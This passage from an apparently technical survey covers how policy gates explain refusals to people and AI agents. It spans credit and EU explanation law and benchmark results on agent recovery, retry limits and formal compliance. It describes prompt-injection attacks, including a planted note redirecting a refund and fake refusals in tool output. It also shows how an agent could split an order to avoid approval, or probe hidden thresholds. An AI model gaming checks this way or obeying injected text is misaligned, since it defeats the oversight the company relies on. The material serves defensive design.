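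Chowdary and Sural point out that both systems go through the whole policy to produce an explanation, which becomes slow when the policy is large. Their own design, *EXTree*, avoids this with a local search. It keeps the idea of a meta-policy as a visibility score for each attribute and each person, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), although their implementation supports only those two extremes. They apply the scores while searching for a remedy, because building a separate tree for every user would be impractical. When they tested hidden conditions, the average difficulty of the remedies rose from 187 points with everything visible to 301 with half the conditions hidden.

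### What a filtered explanation leaves out

A meta-policy can make a complete explanation misleading by hiding some of the reasons. If the company hid clause 2 from its agents and the gate reported only the other failed conditions, the agent would read about the approval and the second quote, obtain both, and be refused again under a clause it had no warning of. A language model that describes one reason and omits the others misleads the agent in the same way.

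The gate can detect this by testing the filtered explanation for recourse validity. If the explanation fails, the gate might describe the hidden clause in broader terms, such as "the supplier does not meet the company's security requirements", so that the agent doesn't make changes only to be refused again. Or it might say that there is at least one further reason it cannot disclose, and name someone who can see it. Either version reveals a little about clause 2, but for an employee or an employee's agent, that is usually worth it to avoid a wasted day.

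A refusal can reveal information even when it gives no reason. The draft Agent Policy Specification lets software omit the reason for security-sensitive denials, but the software must still include the identifier of the policy responsible and the stage at which it intercepted the request. If each policy keeps the same identifier across refusals, a caller can group its failed attempts by policy. Because evaluation stops at the first denial, the caller can also tell that it has got past one policy when the identifier changes to that of a later one.

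Returning a random reference number for each refusal is safer for callers who should learn nothing. When a legitimate user asks for the reason, an administrator could then look it up using the specification's audit records, which contain the decision, the policy's identifier, the agent and the time.

### Credit refusals in the United States

When an organisation refuses a person something like a loan, the law limits how much information the organisation may withhold. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to explain how the applicant could remedy them. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally in writing. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can either give specific reasons in the notice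 or tell the applicant of the right to receive them within 30 days, if the applicant asks within 60. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. According to a forum post on BankersOnline, it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

In its official commentary on the section, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

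The CFPB's April 2026 rule amending Regulation B left these duties in place. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for particular groups. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress on major rules, lists the same three subjects and gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Neither summary lists notices of refusal among the changes.

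The year before, the CFPB had withdrawn dozens of guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on such notices, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and the other about the proper use of sample forms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) reminded lenders that their reasons must accurately describe the factors used. That requirement is still in the commentary, so it still applies to lenders with complicated models, although they now have less guidance.

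Would an applicant who received a lawful notice know how to succeed next time? Often not, partly because of how lenders may choose the reasons. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose that the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
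|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Late payments | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Card balances | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| Income | 30 | 22 | None |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 30 |

A lender that reported the two largest shortfalls would cite length of residence and late payments, which both take years to improve. But if having no card debt earns 60 points, paying off the cards would add 35 points and bring the total to 105. The notice would omit this quickest remedy because most people who just pass also carry some debt, so the applicant's shortfall against them on that factor is small. Even if the lender listed card balances as a third reason, the applicant couldn't tell that this was the one to act on.

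Unlike a score, a contract usually doesn't let strength in one factor make up for weakness in another. Each failed clause is therefore closer to what the commentary calls an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, which the lender must disclose. Discussing Regulation B, Arunkumar V points out that if five such factors each bar the loan, a notice listing only four leaves the applicant facing another refusal. The figure of four is advice about how many reasons are helpful, not a legal maximum, so a lender with five independent grounds would do better to give all five.

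Lenders that decide in two stages create a similar gap. If an application fails at the credit-scoring stage, the reasons given must come from the score. If the applicant improves the score and reapplies, a loan officer then assesses the record and may refuse the application for a reason that was already true the first time.

The rule on incomplete applications is closer to the idea of binding reasons. A lender may refuse an application as incomplete if it lacks information it needs, but if it had enough to decide, it cannot give the missing item as its reason. In gate terms, a missing fact is a reason for refusal only if supplying it could have changed the result.

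### What principal reasons assume

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that notices listing the main reasons for a denial have the same weakness as computed suggestions for reversing it, because both highlight a few factors and leave out the rest. Whether that selection helps depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

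The paper's first point is that a change in a factor may not correspond to anything a person can do. "Income" is a number in the lender's file, while the applicant has to decide whether to ask for a raise, take a second job or change employers. These actions also affect other factors. A new job may raise the applicant's income but reset the length of employment, and if the lender counts both, the total may fall. Arunkumar V cites the paper on the related assumption that people can change factors one at a time.

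The effort that different changes require is also hard to compare. A lender that looks only at its data might treat $5,000 more income and two more years at the same address as equal steps, because each moves an applicant past the same share of other applicants, but one may be much harder for the applicant than the other. The hours assigned to the monitors avoid this problem only because the company knows its own procedures. A lender knows much less about its applicants' lives. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, since a lender would have to intrude on applicants' lives to give advice that respects their choices.

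Some of the remaining assumptions are less of a problem for a gate than for a learned model. One is that having more of something that counts in a person's favour never hurts their case, which someone can check by reading the gate's clauses. Another is that the rules will stay the same while the person acts on the advice. A gate's operator can guarantee this by recording the contract version with each refusal and honouring the remedy for a fixed period, such as 60 days. A lender that retrains its model every month would find that guarantee harder to keep.

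Perhaps the most serious objection is that whoever selects the reasons gains power over the person who receives them. A lender could steer applicants towards changes that profit the lender. Computing every binding reason removes most of this discretion, because the list follows from the contract and the facts. Whoever chooses the costs and goal facts still has some discretion, so an outside reviewer should be able to see both.

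### Explanations and trade secrets in the EU

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

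The EU Court of Justice ruled on what a refused person must be told in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might suffice to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

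An answer of that kind comes close to a remedy, but only if the gate tests several changes together. If it changed one fact of the monitors' order at a time, other clauses would still block the order each time. An explanation based on those tests would be accurate but useless, because it would report that none of the facts makes a difference.

The Court also ruled that an organisation that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. This resembles Know's meta-policy, except that the organisation no longer makes the final decision about what the filter hides.

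In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR that would make it easier to rely on automated decisions for contracts. Anyone building a system that makes these decisions should check whether the proposal has become law.

### Content restrictions and high-risk AI

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act generally requires services that store users' content to give a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a user's post. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means, and the legal or contractual ground. If the ground is contractual, the service must identify the term and explain why the post is incompatible with it, so telling the user only "You violated our community standards" would not be enough.

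The service must disclose the ground it relied on, but not every ground it could have used. If a post breaks one rule with its picture and another with its text, the service can lawfully cite only the picture. The user may then replace the picture and have the post removed again because of the text. Under Article 17, the main test of a statement's precision is whether it lets the user seek redress effectively, so a statement can be good enough for an appeal but give the user little help in rewriting the post.

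The routes to redress are stronger than in the other laws. Article 20 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles these complaints, and it may not decide them by automated means alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body cannot impose a binding settlement.

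Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, jobs and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. It could do this by saying that the system scored the application and that income was the main element. The article doesn't require the organisation to tell the person what to change.

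The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most of those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so it is less clear whether its start date also moved. An organisation that wants to be safe would have the explanations ready now.

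Many gates will fall outside the AI Act. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, such as a gate with three hand-written clauses. A gate that uses a model to judge whether a business justification is convincing may well be covered.

These laws give people grounds to question a decision, and some guarantee that a person will review it, but none requires disclosing the full set of changes that would lead to admission. A gate that already computes its binding reasons and the smallest change that would lead to admission can include both in a refusal with little extra work. When the decision matters to someone's life, the lack of a legal requirement is a poor reason to leave them out.

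### When no change can help

Some applicants cannot do anything to meet the current rules. Arunkumar V found this to be true for many combinations of facts under benefit rules. A refusal can include this information and still give applicants other options.

A dispute over a mistake in the record is the easiest to resolve. The gate may have the wrong birth date, or a house that belongs to someone with the same name. A person can spot such errors only if the refusal lists the facts the gate used and the source of each. The gate can also check in advance whether a correction would change the decision, by replacing the disputed fact in a copy of the application and evaluating it again. For example, the family that applied for public housing was refused for having too many assets and owning a home. If the record of the home were wrong, correcting it would still leave the assets above the limit.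 The family should hear this before it spends weeks on the dispute, although it may have other reasons to want the record corrected.

Human review is useful when the reviewer can do something the gate cannot, such as read a letter the gate did not use, recognise that a clause was misapplied, or judge whether a business justification was convincing. If reviewers may only look at the same fields and apply the same clauses, they will only confirm the refusal. The refused person should know beforehand which of these powers the reviewer has, and the reviewer should see all the binding reasons, because overturning one may not be enough to reverse the refusal.

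An exception is appropriate when the gate applied the rule correctly but the rule did not anticipate the case. For example, if the monitor's only supplier refuses a security review, the agent has no remedy under the current clause 2. The company could rewrite the clause to accept a supplier that is on the list, has passed a review, or has a written exception from the head of security. The binding reason then becomes {supplier, review, exception}, and the agent can request an exception. The gate should read exceptions from a system the agent cannot write to. Each exception should cover a specific order and expire, or exceptions will become an unofficial second supplier list.

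Finally, the person may object to the rule itself. A clause may be unlawful, out of date, or stricter than the regulation it is meant to implement. A reviewer bound by the contract cannot fix that, so the refusal should identify the version of the rule, its legal source and the body that hears such challenges. These complaints are also worth counting. If one clause produces most of the refusals that no applicant can overcome, its owner should review whether it still serves its purpose.

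### What to tell different requesters

How much to disclose depends on who is asking, what they stand to lose, and whether the gate has verified their identity. An AI agent should normally learn no more than the person it works for is allowed to know, because it may pass the text on and may have been influenced by a malicious document. An unauthenticated caller has not shown a right to an explanation, and even confirming that a file exists may reveal something, so the gate should give that caller the same answer whether a file is forbidden or does not exist.

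| Requester | Reasons | Remedy | Where to turn next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant for credit, benefits or housing | Every binding reason, with the facts used and their sources | The cheapest remedy with exact values, or a plain statement that no change would help | How to correct a fact, get human review, request an exception and appeal, with deadlines |
| Employee | Every reason the employee may see, and a notice if any is withheld | The cheapest remedy that the disclosure policy permits | Someone who can see the withheld reasons or grant an exception |
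| AI agent | The reasons that the person it works for may see | Exact values for what the agent may change, and a list of what only a person can do | A reference number to pass on to that person |
| Unauthenticated caller | None | How to sign in | A general contact address and a random reference number |

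## Returning a refusal to an AI agent

A person may take a day to respond when the company refuses an order. An AI agent can resubmit the order within seconds, unchanged or slightly altered, and keep trying until something stops it. The agent's language model also uses the text of the refusal to work out its next step. A vague refusal can therefore cause repeated useless attempts, and a mistaken one can lead the agent to do unnecessary work.

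Agents often receive refusals through the same channel as everything else they read. The gate in *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) returns each denial as if it were the output of the tool the agent tried to use. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note planted by an attacker, Eve, and tries to send Eve the money. The gate blocks the transfer and returns a warning that Alice never specified this recipient, and the agent then pays Bob.

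If refusals reach the agent through the same channel as tool output, a web page could contain a fake refusal with instructions to "correct" the order by paying another account. The software that runs the agent should mark genuine refusals in a way that tool output cannot imitate. The gate should also avoid copying free text from a supplier's documents into a refusal, since that text may contain instructions.

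### What a machine-readable refusal contains

Sankar and colleagues' gate returns its decision record, which identifies the failed rules, along with a hint that puts the failed rule into words, for example by suggesting that the agent ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Nothing verifies the hint. Ordinary software can act on the record without interpreting prose, for instance by stopping an agent that keeps failing the same rule.

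For the monitors, with the number fixed at twelve, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "refusal_id": "R-20418",
  "contract_version": "purchasing-7",
  "evidence_read_at": "09:00",
  "goal": {"item": "monitor", "quantity": 12},
  "reasons": [
    {"clause": 1, "facts": {"total": 5400, "approval": false},
     "source": "approval system"},
    {"clause": 2, "facts": {"listed": false, "reviewed": false},
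     "source": "supplier register"},
    {"clause": 3, "facts": {"total": 5400, "quotes": 1},
     "source": "quote archive"}
  ],
  "all_reasons_listed": true,
  "remedy": [
    {"step": 1, "fact": "listed", "needed": true, "who": "agent"},
    {"step": 2, "fact": "quotes", "needed": "at least 2", "who": "agent"},
    {"step": 3, "fact": "approval", "needed": true, "who": "manager"}
  ],
  "next": "change_then_resubmit",
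  "attempts_left": 4
}
```

The agent can tell from the source of each fact where the change has to happen. If a time limit or a disclosure policy has shortened the list of reasons, "all_reasons_listed" is false.

The "next" field matters because the right response varies so much. The 1,613 customer-service denials on which Sankar and colleagues ran their repair search fall into six groups by the fix needed, and each group suggests its own instruction:

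| Fix needed | Denials | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Different values in the call | 252 | Edit the call and resubmit it |
| A different tool | 534 | Use a tool of its own |
| An earlier step, such as authentication | 298 | Take that step, then resubmit the same call |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask the customer, then resubmit the same call |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 | Stop and move on |
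| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | Stop and tell the customer |

Immediately repeating the same call was not the right response to any of these denials. In 483 of them (30%), the same call could succeed later, so an instruction never to retry would also be wrong. It is especially important to tell an agent when its action is already done, because it might otherwise treat the refusal as a failure and look for another way to do the same thing.

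### Feedback compared with a bare denial

Sankar and colleagues tested whether feedback helps by running five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task once without a gate, once with a gate that returned only a notice that the denied call had not run, and once with a gate that returned the failed rules and a hint.

| | Bare denial | Feedback |
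|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Policy denials followed by the same call and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents wasted fewer calls. The rise in the share of recovered actions is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain in completed tasks is not (p = 0.13). Fourteen more recoveries among 1,390 task runs could explain at most about one percentage point of that gain, so the rest came from other effects of the feedback or from chance. Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks.

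Most denied actions never went through, even with feedback. Many of them should not have, because they used the wrong tool or asked for something the policy forbids. When an agent did recover, it usually completed the task (26 of 34 recoveries with bare denials, 35 of 48 with feedback). Tasks with a denial and no recovery succeeded only about 35% of the time in both conditions. Agents that recovered completed the task about as often with feedback as without it, so feedback seems to help by making recovery more common.

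The results differed between models. The 2-billion-parameter model made 1.9 blocked attempts per denied action with bare denials and 1.4 with feedback. The smallest model recovered five actions in both conditions, perhaps because it could not use the explanation. With feedback, the largest model recovered ten actions instead of three, but it completed 71.2% of tasks instead of 75.9%. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks that it completed only with bare denials, the agent in the feedback condition never received a denial, so the feedback could not have caused those failures. This shows how much chance affects a comparison with one run per task.

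Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of refusal on attacks like Eve's, in which their gate returned a structured explanation, the generic message "Tool call denied", or nothing. They chose 70 cases in which the gate had denied a call, two for each combination of seven task groups and five attack types, and reran them with one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

| Refusal | Tasks completed (of 70) | Completed after a denial | Two or more denials | Successful attacks |
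|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 42 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Generic | 37 | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Silent | 35 | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2 |

The middle two columns cover only the runs with a repeated denial, so each row has a different denominator. The figures for generic and silent denials correspond to 13 of 40 runs and 15 of 43, so a bare "denied" was no more useful than silence. The advantage of structured explanations is larger, but with samples this small it could still be due to chance. Silence did not improve security, since the only two successful attacks happened under silent denial.

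Neither experiment gave the agent a computed remedy with exact values. Arunkumar V's trials with language models in place of applicants suggest that complete reasons help much more than one correct reason, but this still needs testing with agents that can resubmit.

### Blocks that agents recovered from

Palumbo and colleagues tested their gate, FORGE, on airline and retail tasks from the same benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted each of the 164 tasks four times with the gate and four times without it. The gate blocked at least one action in 105 of the 492 task-model pairs. In those pairs, the share of successful runs was 31.1 percentage points higher with the gate for airline tasks and 8.3 points higher for retail tasks. The chance that all four runs would succeed was 45.5 points higher for airline tasks and 18.1 points higher for retail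 tasks.

These gains are much larger than Sankar and colleagues', but they come from a different comparison. Palumbo and colleagues compared a gate that explains its denials with no gate at all, so some of the benefit may come from the block itself. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules may fail the task immediately, and a gate prevents that even if it explains nothing.

The strictness of the rules may also explain part of the difference. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, the gate with feedback raised success in airline and telecom tasks by about 2.5 points but lowered it by 7.9 in retail. One of their retail rules, which allows only one modification per order, is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls. When the gate forbids a step that a task requires, the agent can't complete the task, however well the refusal is explained.

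Another of Palumbo and colleagues' experiments shows agents making a simple recovery from a refusal. In MALADE, a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems, an agent must register and get approval before it reads drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. When only the prompt stated this rule, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials. When the gate enforced it, they ran into 40 blocks, registered, and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The extra steps raised the average time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

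There were so many blocks because each time one agent delegated work to another, a new session began that needed its own approval. When a refusal is this predictable, the software that runs the agents could request approval at the start of each session, and the gate would rarely block anything.

### Listing the routes that remain open

An agent may also get stuck because of something it has already read. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, present a gate that gives each agent's run a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may receive information from it and *t* is its level of trust. When the agent reads a document with the label (*R′*, *t′*), the run's label becomes

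$$(R, t) \wedge (R', t') = (R \cap R',\ \min(t, t'))$$

Reading more documents can only shrink the audience an agent may write to and lower its trust level. If an agent reads a support ticket meant for internal staff, it can no longer post to a public forum, and further reading won't restore the permission. An agent that received only "denied" might well spend its remaining steps reading more documents.

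A refusal in APPA therefore lists every route that the policy leaves open:

| Route | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Taking a required step first | Logging a legal clearance before emailing contract terms to a client |
| Ruling | Having an authority allow this one call | Approval of a large bank transfer |
| Cleaning | Running a registered program that removes sensitive content | Taking a colleague's name from a personnel file and leaving out the rest |
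| Classification | Establishing the label of a document that has none | Checking who may see the output of a new tool |
| Temporary copy | Reading risky material in a copy of the agent that can return only limited or cleaned results | Returning a ticket number and a severity from a public web page |
| Acceptance | Reading the material and giving up some later actions | Reading an internal ticket and losing the ability to post publicly |

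The gate finds these routes by searching a finite graph of the states that registered steps can reach. If a sequence of steps would clear every obstacle to the call, the search finds one. Otherwise, it returns an empty list. Suppose a policy allows only one release announcement and the agent has already sent it. No later step can undo that, so a second announcement needs a waiver. If no authority can grant one, the list is empty. The agent then has good reason to stop, although somebody might still change the policy or a permission outside the graph.

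Kravchenko and colleagues tested the design on 20 simulated office tasks, each repeated five times under two sets of instructions. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 176 of 200 runs (88%). Its success rate fell to 35.0% without the remedy plans and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the tasks to exercise these mechanisms, so remedy plans may matter less in ordinary work.

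### Measuring what happens after a block

Judged only by its blocks, APPA without remedies was as good as the full version. An operator who counts blocked calls or failed attacks would miss the fact that more than half the work no longer got done. Ma and colleagues avoid this by counting only the cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails:

$$\text{secure-usable rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i\,(1 - A_i)$$

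Here *N* is the number of cases, *U_i* is 1 if the agent completed the task in case *i* and 0 otherwise, and *A_i* is 1 if the attack achieved its aim. In 7,545 attack cases with MiniMax-M2.7, only 0.27% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps planning separate from untrusted data. But CaMeL's secure-usable rate was 25.8%, compared with 53.9% for MetaPermit and 61.5% for an agent without a defence. CaMeL might do better with another model, since MiniMax-M2.7 often failed to write the complete program CaMeL requires.

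Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gap between two policies on the same gate. The first policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, while the second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 62.5% under the second, although the attack success rates were almost the same, at 0.6% and 0.9%.

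Explanations cannot make up for missing permissions. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents feedback but almost no authority to change anything, and the share of harmless tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In 810 of the 1,918 tasks that agents completed only without the gate, the first obstacle was a change that nobody had authorised. Another 992 failed after the gate refused to register a patient.

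Counting attempts can mislead in the other direction. The benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used for their two policies counts some attacks as successful when the agent tries the harmful calls, even if the gate blocks them all. Without those cases, the success rate under the more permissive policy falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. An attack can also succeed without any action that a gate would check. In Sankar and colleagues' second benchmark, 289 attacks succeeded although the gate had admitted no call that changed anything, because the harm was in what the agent told the customer, such as a false bill amount.

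The operator should therefore track what happens to the goal behind each refused request. For the monitors, that means checking whether the company got its twelve screens from an acceptable supplier, whether the agent gave up or handed the order to a person, and whether it bought the screens some other way.

### How long an offered remedy holds

The gate computes a remedy from the facts it has at the time, so the remedy works only if every fact that the agent was not asked to change stays the same. If the supplier raises its price in the meantime, or a manager removes it from the approved list, the agent can follow the advice exactly and still be refused. Sankar and colleagues' repairs come with a proof, but the proof is valid only for the context in which the search ran, and the repaired call still goes through the gate.

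The gate could not safely skip that second check. Suppose two agents share a 100-unit budget with 40 units left, and each proposes to spend more than 40. The gate could correctly offer each of them 40. If it treated both offers as permissions, total spending could reach 140. With a second check, the first agent to resubmit gets the 40 units and the other gets a new refusal. The gate could instead reserve the money when it makes an offer, but an agent that never came back would then keep others from spending it.

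Some remedies expire because of what the agent does next. FORGE can stop a coding agent from publishing its changes until two security scans have covered every recent edit. If the agent fixes one more line after the scans, it has to run them again before publishing. APPA cancels pending remedies and rulings when an agent starts a temporary copy of itself, so neither the agent nor the copy can use an exception granted to the other.

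An operator that honours the old contract version for a fixed period should not promise to ignore new facts. A supplier that fails a security review on Tuesday is a risk even if it was recommended in Monday's refusal. The record should therefore contain both the contract version and the time the gate read the evidence, so that a second refusal can include what has changed.

### Retry limits and escalation

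Ma and colleagues stopped each task after 15 rounds of tool use, and Sankar and colleagues stopped theirs after 240 steps or two hours. Neither group compared different limits, so the numbers below for a purchasing gate are a judgement rather than a finding.

| Situation | What the agent may do | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed since the last denial | Nothing, and the gate returns the earlier refusal | After the second identical repeat |
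| The agent has changed the request or the facts | Resubmit, with five attempts per goal per day | After the fifth denial |
| The gate could not read a fact | Wait 1 minute before retrying, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 | After 31 minutes, whoever runs the missing register |
| An admitted action has an unknown outcome | Check whether it happened before trying again | If no system can confirm it |
| The remedy needs a person's approval | Finish its own steps first, then ask once | As soon as those steps are complete |
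| No remedy exists | Stop | At once, the person the agent works for |

The gate should count attempts per goal rather than per call. Otherwise an agent could get more attempts by changing the price by a dollar, or by passing the order to another agent whose count starts at zero. The limit also makes a hidden threshold harder to find, since five yes-or-no answers narrow a range of $10,000 only to about $313.

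If an agent retries an action whose outcome is unknown, it may repeat one that succeeded. For example, if an order for 12 monitors times out after the supplier has received it, a second order brings the total to 24. Sankar and colleagues' gate records a reservation before an admitted call runs and keeps it if the outcome is unknown, so the agent cannot automatically repeat a single-use action. APPA counts only actions that a tool has reported as successful. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore miss an action that took effect without such a report. They recommend checking the outcome later or attaching an identifier to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate.

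When the agent has to ask a person, the gate should write the question from its own record, because an agent that has been misled, or is only trying to complete its task, may leave out the detail that matters. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a confirmation can be used once, for one exact action, with the details shown to the user and the state of the records at that moment. It does not cover a different amount or recipient. These limits can produce many approval requests, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. Asking once, after the other steps are complete, reduces the number of requests.

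### The monitors, from refusal to admission

Suppose that the purchasing agent follows the remedy in the record above and that the company ties each approval to an exact order.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent orders 12 monitors at $450 from the unlisted supplier | The gate denies the order under clauses 1, 2 and 3 and returns the remedy |
| 12:00 | The agent has arranged to buy from a listed supplier at the same price | Clause 2 will hold |
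| 14:00 | The agent has a second quote | Clause 3 will hold |
| 15:00 | A manager approves 12 monitors for $5,400 | Clause 1 will hold for that order |
| 15:05 | The agent resubmits, but the supplier now charges $465 each, or $5,580 in all | The gate denies the order under clause 1, because the approval covers $5,400 |
| 16:05 | The manager approves the new total, and the agent resubmits | The gate admits the order and marks the approval as used |

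The second refusal contains one reason and one step, and its record shows that only the price changed. The agent doesn't have to look for another supplier or collect more quotes. The company could have avoided the extra hour by letting the manager approve any total up to, say, $6,000, but then it would have paid a higher price without anyone looking at it.

If the supplier's confirmation got lost and the agent resubmitted the order at 16:10, the gate would refuse it because the approval is no longer available. The record should then give "already ordered" as the reason and "stop" as the next step. If the record gave only a missing approval as the reason, the agent might get a new approval from the manager and buy twelve more monitors.

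## How a request can pass every check and defeat their purpose

The purchasing agent needed seven hours to get its order admitted. By then a manager had approved the spending and the company had two quotes to compare. The agent could have finished in little more than three hours if, after finding a listed supplier, it had placed two orders for six monitors each, at $2,700 per order. Neither order would have needed an approval or a second quote, so the gate would have admitted both. The company would have had its twelve monitors, but no manager would have considered the spending and nobody would have compared prices.

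The two orders are an example of formal compliance because they meet every check as written but defeat the checks' purpose. Both totals are correct, and the supplier is on the list. Trusted evidence stops a requester from getting past the gate with false information, but here the information is true and the gate still admits a purchase that its clauses should have caught.

### Signs and what they stand for

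A gate can test only the facts it can read, and these are usually signs of something else that the company cares about.

| Clause | What the gate tests | What the company wants | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total of one order, and a recorded approval | A manager considers every large purchase | The purchase arrives as several small orders, or the manager approves without reading |
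| 2 | A place on the list, or a passed review | The supplier is safe to deal with | The supplier has new owners since it joined the list |
| 3 | The total of one order, and the number of quotes | A fair price | The second quote comes from a firm that did not want the work and named a high price |

Someone looking for a fair price normally collects quotes along the way, so quotes are usually a sign that prices were compared. Once approval depends on the quotes themselves, people have a reason to collect them without comparing prices. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, state it as follows: a proxy measure stops being useful once it becomes a goal in itself.

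### When the cheapest remedy is an empty one

A search for the cheapest remedy looks for the least effort that makes the gate answer "allow". It has no information about the purpose of a clause, so if the sign is easier to produce than the property, the search will find the sign. Suppose that placing an extra order takes 0.1 hours and that the other times are as before:

| Plan | New supplier | Approval | Second quote | Extra order | Hours |
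|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order for twelve | 3 | 1 | 2 | None | 6 |
| Orders for eleven and one | 3 | None | 2 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Two orders for six | 3 | None | None | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Two orders of six monitors is the only two-order split that avoids both the approval and the second quote, because any other split puts at least seven monitors in one order, and seven cost $3,150. A gate that minimised hours would therefore recommend this split even to an agent that had not considered it.

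Whether the search finds the split depends on how the builder describes the goal. If the goal fact is the quantity in this order, the search covers only single orders for twelve and returns the six-hour remedy. If the goal is that the company ends up with twelve monitors, two orders satisfy it as well as one. The second description is closer to what the company wants, but it allows the search to return the split, which is the worse remedy.

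Even a gate that searches only single orders can reveal the option of splitting an order. When the quantity was free to change, one of its remedies was to order six monitors from an approved supplier, which it scored at 12 hours. Nine of those hours represented the six monitors the company would go without. An agent that orders the other six a minute later still gets all twelve, so for that agent the 9 hours fall to 0.1 and the total falls to 3.1.

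Running the gate again on the proposed remedy does not catch the problem, because the gate would admit both orders. A formal proof that the policy admits them would also be correct. Both methods confirm that a remedy leads to admission, but the fault here is in what the gate admits.

Part of that fault is that the gate checks each request by itself. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) reports the author's own test, in which a gate without memory approved all 500 requests in a series where each was valid individually, while a gate that considered the history let only two run without further review.

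### A valid contract for a useless trip

The split at least saves the agent time, but a contract can also admit a result that benefits nobody. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to one city and a room in another, with a correct proof for each booking, and leave the family with a trip it cannot take.

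They call the missing property adequacy and define it precisely. Let *w* be the state of the world and *s* the state of the gate's records. Let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the records describe the world correctly, *C*(*s*) that every clause holds, and Safe(*w*) that the parties have the protection they wanted. The contract is adequate if

$$\rho(w, s) \wedge C(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Safe}(w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and } s$$

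Formal compliance occurs when the records are accurate and every clause is true, but the parties still lack what they wanted.

Some clauses are easy to prove adequate because they limit the very quantity the parties care about. If the records never understate an agent's spending, a clause that keeps the recorded amount below 2,000 euros also keeps the actual spending below 2,000 euros. In the monitor example, Safe(*w*) would include the condition that a manager has considered every purchase over $5,000. The gate's records list orders but not which orders belong to the same purchase, so two orders of six monitors each are a counterexample.

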